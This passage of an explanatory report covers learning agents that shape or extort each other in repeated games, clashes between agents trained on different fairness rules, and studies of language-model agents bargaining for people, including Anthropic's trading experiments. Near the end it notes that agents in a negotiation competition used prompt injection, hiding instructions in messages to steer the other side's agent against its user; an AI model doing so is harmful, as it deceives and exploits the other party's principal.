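| M-FOS | Naive learner with five parameters | −1.98 each | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| SHAPER | Naive learner with a similar small policy | −2.0 each | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| ShapeLLM | Naive copy of Gemma 2 (2B) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |

All three shapers exploited the same weakness in naive learners, which keep moving towards whatever was recently rewarded without accounting for why cooperation was rewarded. The language-model result comes from one small model that chose its moves with single words, so it does not show whether larger models, or models that can talk, are equally vulnerable.

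Shaping can also help the opponent. Khan and colleagues tested SHAPER in a grid-world version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. SHAPER picked up most of the coins early, especially the defect coins, which left its opponent with mainly cooperate coins. SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its opponent earned 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners.

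### What happens when two extortioners meet

Chen and Fu (2023) note in *Outlearning extortioners* that two extortioners who never change their strategies both get only the mutual-defection payoff, P. If X enforces s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P) and Y enforces the reverse, then s_X − P = χ²(s_X − P). For χ above 1, this holds only if both players gain nothing above P.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that the result changes if the extortioners keep learning. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1. Shapers first trained against naive learners and learned policies close to zero-determinant extortion. When two of these shapers trained against each other, both became cooperative.

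To benefit a player, cooperating must raise the partner's chance of cooperating next by more than 50 percentage points, as it does against tit-for-tat. Suppose each extortioner cooperates 60% of the time after the other has cooperated, and never after the other has defected. Each extortioner then gains by cooperating more often, so training moves both towards mutual cooperation.

But the agents first need a reason to become extortioners. A group of only shapers stayed stuck in mutual defection, because none of them could watch an opponent learn and discover that conditional cooperation is beneficial. Adding naive learners gave the shapers a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and encounters with other shapers then turned extortion into cooperation. Even shapers that began by almost always defecting learned to cooperate with each other.

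The same account explains a failure of LOLA. When a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the opponent it models still resembles the LOLA agent it faces. When Meulemans and colleagues extended this to as many as 20 steps, the modeled opponent became an ordinary naive learner. The two LOLA agents then tried to extort each other, and both scored badly.

Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG, a training method for agents that must learn from sampled games. A naive learner usually updates after a batch of games. One move by the shaper affects the current reward in only one of those games, but by changing the learner's update it can affect later rewards in all of them. M-FOS's training rule overweights the current game by a factor equal to the batch size, which was 16 here. Small recurrent networks trained with COALA-PG in a mixed population cooperated with each other, while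 those trained with M-FOS's rule defected.

The researchers repeated the test in a two-player version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game described earlier. COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly between themselves than agents trained with other methods. When paired with naive learners, they left more of the cleaning to their partner.

### Cooperation without separate shapers

That approach still divides the population into naive learners, which update often, and shapers, which update slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* by using sequence models. These networks read the history of a game and can adapt their behaviour to it without changing their parameters. Language models adapt to their prompts in a similar way, although the networks in this study were far smaller.

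The agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as in Meulemans and colleagues' study. They faced another learning agent in half of their training games and a random fixed strategy in the other half. Each fixed strategy was defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Each of these five probabilities was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves alone.

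Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard form of naive training. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), began by training a network to predict the course of 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. During play, a PPI agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action. If p(a) is the network's own probability of choosing action a, and Q(a) is the estimated reward, the agent chooses a with a probability proportional to

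p(a) × exp(βQ(a)).

This favours actions that lead to higher rewards, and β sets how strongly. The network then trains on the new games, and the cycle repeats 30 times. Neither algorithm includes a term for how the opponent learns.

With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs with different random starting conditions. Two changes to the training destroyed this cooperation:

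- **Identifying the opponent.** The agents learned at the start of each game whether they faced another learner, or else the exact numbers defining the fixed strategy.
- **Removing the fixed strategies.** The agents trained only against another learner.

In both cases, the agents collapsed into mutual defection. So neither a varied set of opponents nor the ability to read a game's history was enough on its own. The agents also needed to be unsure whom they were facing. For PPI, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing its initial training games with random moves, so this test does not show which change mattered more.

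The opponents also have to vary in the right way. Piche and colleagues' naively trained models still became greedy when they practiced against earlier versions of themselves. Earlier versions of a greedy model may be too similar to one another to reward careful adaptation.

Another reason for caution about the 100-round games is their fixed length. In theory, players who know when a game will end should defect in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to play as if the game had no end, but more capable agents might exploit the last rounds.

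### Why adapting invites extortion

To test their explanation, Weis and colleagues split the process into stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to recognise each strategy within a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it.

The payoffs in this game show the weakness. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability 0.6 after the agent cooperates, and never after the agent defects. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per round, and one that always defects earns 0. An agent that adapts well will therefore learn to cooperate, which gives its partner 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Under tit-for-tat, each would earn 1, so the partner gains 0.4 by cooperating less often, and the agent loses 0.8.

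The agent could refuse to cooperate until its partner became more generous, but it had no reason to learn this in training, where its opponents played fixed strategies. Refusing an unequal deal never led to a better offer and only lost reward. The agent learned to get as much reward as it could from whatever strategy its opponent played, and another learning agent can exploit that.

The extortioners' gains depended on the algorithm. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9, which was more than its victim earned but slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

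In the final stage, Weis and colleagues trained pairs of extortioners against each other. The PPI pairs became cooperative, as the theory predicts. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

### Opponents that do not give in

An extortioner depends on the other side adapting. Chen and Fu studied players who instead fix a strategy that makes extortion unprofitable, which they call "unbending". One type is a generous zero-determinant strategy. With Press and Dyson's payoffs, for example, Y can enforce s_Y − 3 = 2(s_X − 3), so that Y falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by twice as much as X does. Combining this with X's extortion equation gives the following scores:

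| X's extortion factor | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

X always outscores Y when it demands more than a fair share, but X's own score falls. If X adapts to raise its own score, it will reduce χ to 1. If X has also fixed its strategy, Y does worse by holding firm, getting 1.40 against χ = 3 instead of the 1.91 it could have had by giving in. Refusing extortion, like refusing threats, therefore hurts the one who refuses when the other side won't adapt.

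Chen and Fu also found that a player using an extortionate strategy can end up with less than its opponent. This can happen in games where the two players earn less in total when only one defects than when both defect.

People do not always give in to extortion either. Chen and Fu describe experiments in which people cooperated much less with extortionate computer players, apparently out of concern for fairness. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), extortionate programs did better than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players ended up with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

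Khan and colleagues also tested SHAPER against opponents that stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER defected against them, whether they had become cooperators or defectors. Weis and colleagues' agents also often defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat. The pressures that make two learners cooperate therefore do not help an opponent that cooperates unconditionally.

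### Unequal power

Extortion leads to cooperation only if both sides can extort. Meulemans and colleagues' shapers cooperated with each other but continued to extort naive learners. If one company's agent can plan around another's learning updates but not vice versa, these experiments suggest that the first will exploit the second.

Power can also come from the payoffs. Suppose Ann and Ben play a repeated game in which each player loses 1 point by cooperating. Ann's cooperation gives Ben 4 points, but Ben's gives Ann only 2. If both cooperate, Ann nets 1 and Ben nets 3. If both defect, each gets 0.

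Ben depends more on Ann, so he is easier to extort. If Ann cooperates only 30% of the time after Ben has cooperated, and never after he has defected, Ben still earns 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 by cooperating, and Ann gets 1.7. If Ben tried to extort Ann, he would have to return her cooperation more than half the time for her to gain anything by cooperating. At 60%, Ann would get 0.2 and Ben 3.4. Compared with mutual cooperation, extortion therefore raises Ann's payoff by 0.7 but Ben's by only 0.4.

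Weis and colleagues did not test unequal payoffs, and the Prisoner's Dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues analysed was also symmetric, so their results do not establish that agents in Ann and Ben's position would reach full cooperation or maintain it.

### More than one good agreement

Unlike the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Ben's game has no obvious fair outcome. Under both Nash's rule and the utilitarian rule, the two players always cooperate, and Ann gets 1 while Ben gets 3. Under the egalitarian rule, Ben always cooperates and Ann cooperates 60% of the time, which gives each of them 1.4. Cooperating only 60% of the time was extortion in the symmetric game, but here Ann might sincerely think it is fair, and Ben could not tell from her moves alone whether she was extorting him.

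Mutual pressure can go very badly when each side wants a different agreement, as in the game of Chicken. In Lu and colleagues' version, both drivers get 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the one who goes straight gets 1. LOLA agents tended to go straight to teach the opponent to swerve. This worked against naive learners, but when two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96 each.

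Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01, so crashes are not inevitable. But when M-FOS met LOLA, the result depended on who could apply pressure first. LOLA won 0.87 to −0.94 when M-FOS had to start with a random policy, but M-FOS won 0.5 to −1.5 when it could choose its first policy. Garcia Segura and colleagues' language models also played Chicken, with different payoffs. Two naive learners settled on either driver's preferred outcome, depending on the run, while a shaper always got its preferred outcome, earning 2.98 to the opponent's 1.01.

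The asymmetric concert game poses another difficulty. If pressure makes both people give in at once, each goes to the concert the other prefers, and they still end up apart. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, concessions from both players produce the outcome they both want.

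## Why can agents that cooperate in training fail with strangers?

Agents that train together can settle on a convention that may be arbitrary. Two copies of an agent might always go to the Bach concert because their first few successes happened there, while a pair from another training run always goes to hear Stravinsky. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) explains that such conventions earn high rewards in self-play but fail with unseen partners. Zero-shot coordination is the task of choosing compatible policies without earlier contact.

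Cooperating with strangers becomes harder when agents have learned principles as well as habits. An agent trained to regard one agreement as fair may treat a partner as a cheater for aiming at a different one, and punish it. Stastny and colleagues tested for this normative disagreement in 2021 by training pairs of small agents separately and then matching agents from different pairs, a test called cross-play.

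### How approximate Markov tit-for-tat works

Tit-for-tat is easy to apply in the Prisoner's Dilemma because one of the two moves is plainly a defection. In a longer game, no single step may deserve that label. In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich proposed a substitute called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which judges a partner's moves by what the partner gains from them. Their version aimed for the highest total reward. Stastny and colleagues let the developer choose any welfare function w. The agent then works as follows:

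1. In training, it learns a cooperative policy for both sides of the game that makes w as high as possible.
2. It also learns a punishment policy that makes the partner's reward as low as possible. (Lerer and Peysakhovich used a selfish policy here.)
3. During play, it compares the reward the partner gets from each move with the reward the partner would have got from the cooperative move. It keeps a running total of the partner's gains, called the debit.
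4. When the debit grows too large, it switches to the punishment policy. It simulates the next 20 steps to decide how long to punish, then returns to cooperating.

The agent needs to know its partner's rewards in both training and play. It also judges the partner by its own idea of cooperation, so a partner that follows a different fair rule can build up a debit.

Stastny and colleagues trained some agents on the utilitarian rule and others on an inequity-averse rule, which scores outcomes by

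V₁ + V₂ − β × E|e₁ − e₂|,

where V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected total rewards, e₁ and e₂ are running totals of their recent rewards, E denotes an average, and β sets the penalty for inequality.

### Two games with more than one fair outcome

One test game was the asymmetric concert game, played repeatedly with the same payoffs as before (4 and 1 for Bach, 2 and 2 for Stravinsky).

Suppose the Bach lover's agent follows the utilitarian rule and plays B, while the Stravinsky lover's agent follows the inequity-averse rule and plays S. The Bach lover's agent expected its partner to play B and earn 1. The partner earned 0 instead, so it gained nothing by deviating and its debit does not rise. The Stravinsky lover's agent likewise sees no gain from deviating, because the Bach lover gets 0 instead of 2. Neither agent detects any cheating, so both keep playing the same way and fail to coordinate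 every time.

In the other game, the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, an agent may punish its partner for following a different rule. A red and a blue agent move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. They can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Total reward is highest if they always go for the Cooperation coin, but this benefits one agent more than the other. Under the inequity-averse rule, the agent that benefits less may therefore sometimes take a Disagreement coin. A utilitarian partner counts this as defection and retaliates by refusing to help collect the Cooperation coins.

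### What happened when the agents met

Stastny and colleagues scored each pair on a scale where 0 means complete failure and 1 means the best possible result under one of the welfare functions in use. If w(π) is the welfare the pair achieves, w(d) the welfare when cooperation fails, and w* the highest welfare possible, the score is

(w(π) − w(d)) / (w* − w(d)),

calculated with whichever welfare function gives the higher result. Going to either concert together therefore scores 1, so a high score shows that a pair cooperated but not who benefited.

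In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in an ordinary coin game with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the two games with competing fair outcomes, pairs trained on the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs trained on different ones usually did much worse. These are the scores for tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game:

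| | Second agent is utilitarian | Second agent is inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **First agent is inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The same disagreement about fairness was disastrous when the agent that benefits less was inequity-averse and its partner was utilitarian, but almost harmless when they swapped principles. The rules of the game suggest why. In the first case, the disadvantaged agent takes Disagreement coins and its partner punishes it. In the second, the disadvantaged agent never claims the extra coins that its partner would have allowed, so there is nothing to punish.

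LOLA agents, which try to shape how their partners learn, have no explicit idea of fairness, but they can fail in the same way because they settle on arbitrary conventions. Separately trained LOLA agents all cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the concert game some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate. Stastny and colleagues say that unmodified LOLA agents would also fail in the symmetric concert game, even though a coin toss is the solution under every impartial rule.

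The LOLA result is weaker in the Coin Game. Most runs produced roughly egalitarian behaviour, and the researchers labelled the runs closest to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" for comparison. These runs differed little from the rest, and the difference caused few additional failures. The researchers discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins, and runs of the concert game in which tit-for-tat agents trained on the utilitarian rule learned the egalitarian outcome. The experiments therefore show that normative disagreement can ruin cooperation between competent agents, but they don't measure how often it would arise among agents trained without an assigned principle.

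### Agents that accept more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues use "norm" to mean a rule for behavior combined with a test for violations and a way to punish them. They propose norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances.

Their version of tit-for-tat accepts a set of welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the partner deviates, the agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another welfare function in the set. If it does, the agent picks from the set again, at random or with a preference for some over others. It punishes only if no welfare function in the set explains the partner's behaviour. Two such agents in effect search for a welfare function that both accept, and in the concert game they failed to coordinate only when their sets did not overlap.

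In the Coin Game, making one agent flexible was enough to recover most of the lost score. The worst pair in the table, an inequity-averse agent and a utilitarian one, scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent also accepted the utilitarian rule, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent was flexible instead or when both were.

An agent has a selfish reason to accept at least some additional norms, because an unfavourable deal can be better than none. But its partner can take advantage of that.

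### The price of flexibility

Suppose the two concertgoers meet every week, and each sends an agent that either insists on its principal's favourite concert or accepts both. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either. Leaving out the concerts they miss while searching, the average payoffs are as follows, with the Bach lover's first:

| | Stravinsky lover's agent is flexible | Stravinsky lover's agent insists on S |
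|---|---|---|
| **Bach lover's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Bach lover's agent insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each person does better if their agent insists when the other agent is flexible and is flexible when the other agent insists. On average, flexibility is better only if the other agent is more than one third likely to insist. Choosing which norms to accept is therefore a bargaining problem too, much like choosing between demanding 60 and demanding 40.

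An agent can also exploit its partner while remaining flexible. Suppose both agents pick a norm again after every mismatch, and the Stravinsky lover's agent picks each norm half the time. If the Bach lover's agent picks Bach 90% of the time, they match as quickly as if it also picked evenly, but 90% of the matches are on Bach. The Bach lover's payoff becomes 3.8 and the Stravinsky lover's becomes 1.1. If both agents favour their own side this strongly, their chance of matching on each attempt falls from 50% to 18%.

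Stastny and colleagues prove that better training cannot remove the trade-off. Suppose both norms are equilibria, so neither side gains by abandoning a norm that the other follows. The Bach lover can then get at most 2 against an agent that sticks to Stravinsky, and the Stravinsky lover can get at most 1 against an agent that sticks to Bach. So if each agent follows the norm that favours its own principal, they get at most 2 and 1 respectively. Agreeing on either concert would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

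The Bach lover's agent can do better than this against a stubborn partner only if it is ready to switch to Stravinsky. But then a Stravinsky lover who would have accepted a payoff of 1 can get 2 by holding out, so going along with Bach is no longer that person's best reply. This is true even if the agents can talk to each other.

Agents that punish forever can do far worse than the upper limit. Each agent's harshest punishment is to keep playing its own favorite, B for the Bach lover and S for the Stravinsky lover. If each treats the other's choice as a violation, both get 0 from then on because their choices never match.

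A compromise can limit how much an agent gives away. Suppose the Bach lover's agent accepts the utilitarian rule and Nash's rule, which in this game means alternating between the concerts, but not the egalitarian rule. A partner that accepts Nash's rule can then reduce the Bach lover's payoff to 3 but not to 2. But the agent never reaches a deal with a partner that accepts only the egalitarian rule.

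### Same rule, different facts

Agents that share a rule of fairness can still reject each other's offers if they disagree about how much there is to divide. Suppose two firms develop a product together. One will sell it, keep the revenue and pay the other a fixed fee. Both firms' agents consider an equal split fair. The selling firm's agent forecasts revenue of 80 and offers 40. The other agent forecasts 120 and asks for 60.

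Each side's proposal looks greedy to the other. The selling firm expects its partner's proposed fee of 60 to leave it with a quarter of the revenue, while the partner expects to get only a third from the selling firm's proposed fee of 40. If both agents refuse any share below half, they reach no deal, even though both firms would expect to profit from a fee of 50.

The firms could avoid relying on forecasts by dividing the actual revenue equally instead of fixing a fee, but both would need to be able to verify the revenue later. Alternatively, each agent could accept any offer that would be fair under some reasonable forecast. But if the partner's agent considers any forecast from 80 to 120 reasonable, the selling firm can always quote 80. An agent that tolerates different forecasts can therefore be exploited in the same way as one that tolerates different norms. Stastny and colleagues leave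 disagreements about beliefs to future work, and their agents all knew each other's rewards.

People often use a rule that does not require them to agree on the surplus. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* that splitting the difference between the two most recent offers is a strong social norm in real negotiations, whether the stakes are high or low. They argue that bargainers may treat the gap between those offers as the surplus to be shared. In the example, offers of 40 and 60 lead to a fee of 50. The rule's weakness is that each side can move the midpoint by changing its own offer. If the selling firm's agent offers 20 instead of 40, the midpoint falls to 40.

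Language models can also misjudge which deals are good for them. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept prices at which they would lose money, although they knew their own value or cost. In one negotiation between two such agents, a safeguard blocked the trade and both got nothing. A model that makes such mistakes may be just as likely to reject a fair offer.

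### Does a shared culture help language models?

Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may default to the same answers. Economists call an option that stands out as the obvious choice a focal point. Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often manage to meet by each choosing a focal point.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this in 16 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using data from November 2025. They put 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour, to the models and to 301 people. Some were free to give any valid answer, some had to match another participant's answer, and some had to avoid matching it. The table shows how often two answers were the same:

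| Task | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the other answer | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Avoid the other answer | 27% | 8% | 4% |

When the models could name any positive number, 5.8% of answers were 1. This rose to 78.8% when they had to match a partner's answer, so they were not just repeating their habits. Different models matched each other less often than copies of the same model did, but more often than people did, which suggests that their shared background helps strangers coordinate.

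These tasks involve no conflict of interest, however, and the same similarity can hurt agents that need to choose differently. In Chicken, for example, two agents that both go straight will crash. Telling the models they were facing an exact copy made them talk more about choosing at random, but it lowered the rate of unwanted matching choices by only two percentage points.

The concert game combines the two difficulties. Two copies of a model that both follow the rule "choose my favourite" go to different concerts if their favourites differ, so shared training does not guarantee agreement. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in games without communication. Most models scored above the Nash equilibrium prediction in two-player games that required matching choices. But open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored below it in a version of the concert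 game and in games that required different choices.

Models from different developers may also have different ideas of a fair share. In *How does AI distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had models propose and respond to splits in the Ultimatum Game. Some models played much as theory predicts for selfish players, some behaved like people, and some offered more than half. A model that expects its partner to accept almost anything could therefore meet one that rejects low offers as people do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a similar finding across providers and generations of models.

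Caution may prevent some of these clashes. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models proposed conservative trades that others usually accepted, while agents designed to maximise their surplus had many offers rejected. Training for profit can remove that caution, as the earlier experiments with Qwen models showed.

The newest results on first encounters conflict. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found in November that frontier models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple games. The models often misunderstood the problem and reasoned poorly about what their partners believed. They also made poor use of the meanings of words, which could have served as focal points. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, published the same month, points out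 that those tests used older models such as GPT-5.2 and reaches a more favourable conclusion about agents that write code. Poor reasoning about partners may therefore be temporary. But even with better reasoning, an agent would not know which of two fair deals its partner will insist on.

### Focal points in bargaining

A visible cue can settle a dispute even when each side wants more. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players sit at different places on a board scattered with disks. Each player privately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. A natural solution is to give each disk to the closer player.

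The open model GPT-OSS-120B, matched with the recorded choices of university students, did about as well as a program that followed this rule. It averaged 28.5 points, and the students averaged 32.0. When a prompt encouraging greed led the model to press for more disks, both sides did slightly worse, averaging 27.3 and 31.5. With a cooperative prompt, the averages rose to 29.1 and 32.9.

Focal points depend on what each side finds obvious, which can differ between models and people. Aharon and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but much worse on the Nottingham ones, where the best choice often depended on subtle cultural associations. More reasoning did not help GPT-OSS-120B, which sometimes produced a long argument and then chose the first option in a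 shuffled list. Asking mixed groups of models for the most culturally relevant answer raised their performance to the human level or above.

Equal division is the most familiar focal point in bargaining, but it can be wasteful. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models negotiated over resources that each needed for its own projects. They asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often and GPT-5 Mini least. In almost half of those rounds, the pair could have reached a better outcome. Asking for equal amounts let the agents skip finding out what each side needed.

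### Who would choose a shared standard?

Developers could avoid normative disagreement by training their agents on the same rule, but principals would prefer different rules. In the concert game, Bach lovers do best under the utilitarian rule and Stravinsky lovers do best under the egalitarian rule. A firm that expects to be on each side equally often would average 2.5 under the utilitarian rule, 2.25 under Nash's and 2 under the egalitarian one. This gives it a reason to support the utilitarian rule, but a firm that is always in the weaker position has no such reason.

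Economists are still proposing new standards. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues for the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales each party's payoffs to a common range before adding them up. In the concert game, dividing each person's payoffs by their best possible payoff gives Bach a score of 4/4 + 1/2 = 1.5 and Stravinsky 2/4 + 2/2 = 1.5. The rule ranks the two concerts and any lottery over them equally, so two agents that both adopted it could still go to different concerts unless it also specified how to break ties.

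Agents could instead learn the local standard wherever they go. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether a newcomer to a simulated community can work out the community's hidden rule. The test has 50 such rules, 11 of them about sharing contested resources. Learning the local rule would help an agent fit in, but an agent that adopts whatever rule it finds has no protection against a rule that treats it badly.

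Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use, for instance by comparing the axioms behind each bargaining solution. Agents could also adopt a norm for settling disagreements about norms, although they might disagree about that norm too.

DiGiovanni proposes a less specific commitment, in which developers write strong norms of impartiality into a model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, and let outsiders audit it. This would rule out some one-sided demands, but it would not settle the concert game, where impartial rules conflict. DiGiovanni also notes that AI agents might bargain over the spec of a jointly trained successor, in which case choosing the standard would itself be a bargaining problem.

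Competition law could limit how far rival firms can agree on a shared rule. Ballestero and colleagues cite a US Justice Department official who said in 2026 that companies should ask whether their AI tools help them coordinate with competitors. A shared rule for dividing gains between a buyer and a seller may be harmless, but sellers that use one to avoid undercutting each other would be cooperating at their customers' expense.

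## How fairly do AI agents bargain on people's behalf?

Language models already trade for people, but nobody has settled which standard of fairness they should follow. Researchers can measure whether the agents reach a deal, how much total value their deals create, and how the two sides share it. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

In an experiment at Anthropic, one model sold a broken folding bike for $65, and another sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. A sale at either price then creates $50 of value, because the buyer values the bike at $50 more than the seller does. But the seller gains $35 at the higher price and only $8 at the lower one.

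### Two markets run by Claude

The bike was sold in a market where 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let Claude models trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each person had a budget of $100 and first spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled, and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat program, without checking back with anyone.

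The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Afterwards people met and exchanged the goods. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which counts as a completed deal even if it creates little value.

In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Each person chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then tried to trade their book for one they would enjoy. To see how well the agents understood people's tastes, Anthropic asked each person to rank ten books and compared this with the agent's ranking. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order.

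The typical agent got about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent that knows so little can bargain skilfully for the wrong book. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

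### Stronger models get better prices

The used-goods trade also included a hidden comparison between models. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

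| Measure | Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The average price across the four markets was $20.05, so a weaker model cost its user roughly 12–13% of that on each trade. Haiku's users also missed out on deals. An item was seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it than if Haiku did, but that difference could be due to chance.

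The instructions people gave their agents, such as to be friendly or to bargain hard, mattered less. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on the sale price. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay significantly less either.

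With only 69 people, a modest effect of instructions could have gone unnoticed. The book experiment provides better evidence, because Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

Both experiments used only Claude models, but models from other developers also differ widely. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business and bought stock from suppliers. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers, so counting deals alone would have made them look almost equal. But Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range on average, while Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. Results varied about four times as much between models as between the six kinds of supplier behaviour in the simulation.

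Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes earlier research in which weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than sellers did when both agents were equally capable. Yale University ran 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why. Its December 2026 announcement did not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

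However, a more capable model is not necessarily a better negotiator. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the more capable models did not bargain better. The models tended to fix on one end of the range of possible deals, whatever their bargaining position. Those models are now old, and more recent results suggest that more capable models do bargain better.

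An agent's design can still matter even when the model matters more. MIT Sloan (2026) reported in June on a competition in which people from more than 40 countries designed their own negotiating agents, which took part in over 180,000 negotiations. According to the report, friendly, empathetic agents tended to get better results, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. This fits Anthropic's finding that aggressive instructions brought little benefit.

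The competition also showed that prompt injection can be highly effective. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a message to make the other side's agent do something its user does not want. An agent that wins this way gets a better price for reasons unrelated to what the goods are worth to either side.

### Why the losing side may not notice

After the used-goods experiment, Anthropic asked participants to rate individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06, so the averages give no sign that people noticed Haiku's disadvantage. Some deals could still have seemed unfair, because ratings that favour the buyer and ratings that favour the seller cancel out in an average.

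Participants also saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

One likely reason is that people know their own price limit but not the other side's. A seller who would have accepted $30 for a bike may be happy with $38, unaware that the buyer would have paid $80. Missed deals are even harder to notice. Anthropic could measure the losses only because the same goods were for sale in several markets at once, a comparison ordinary customers don't have.

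A market can create a lot of value even if some of its users lose out in this way. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to greatly reduce transaction costs, such as the effort of finding a trading partner and agreeing on terms. Half the items in the used-goods experiment sold for $12 or less, and many people would not bother to haggle over such small sums themselves. So someone represented by Haiku may have been better off than with no agent, but worse off than a colleague represented by Opus.

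*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that groups of language models created about as much total value as groups drawn from 216 people. This doesn't show whether the models bargained as fairly as people, because two groups can create the same total and divide it very differently.

### Should agents know each other's limits?

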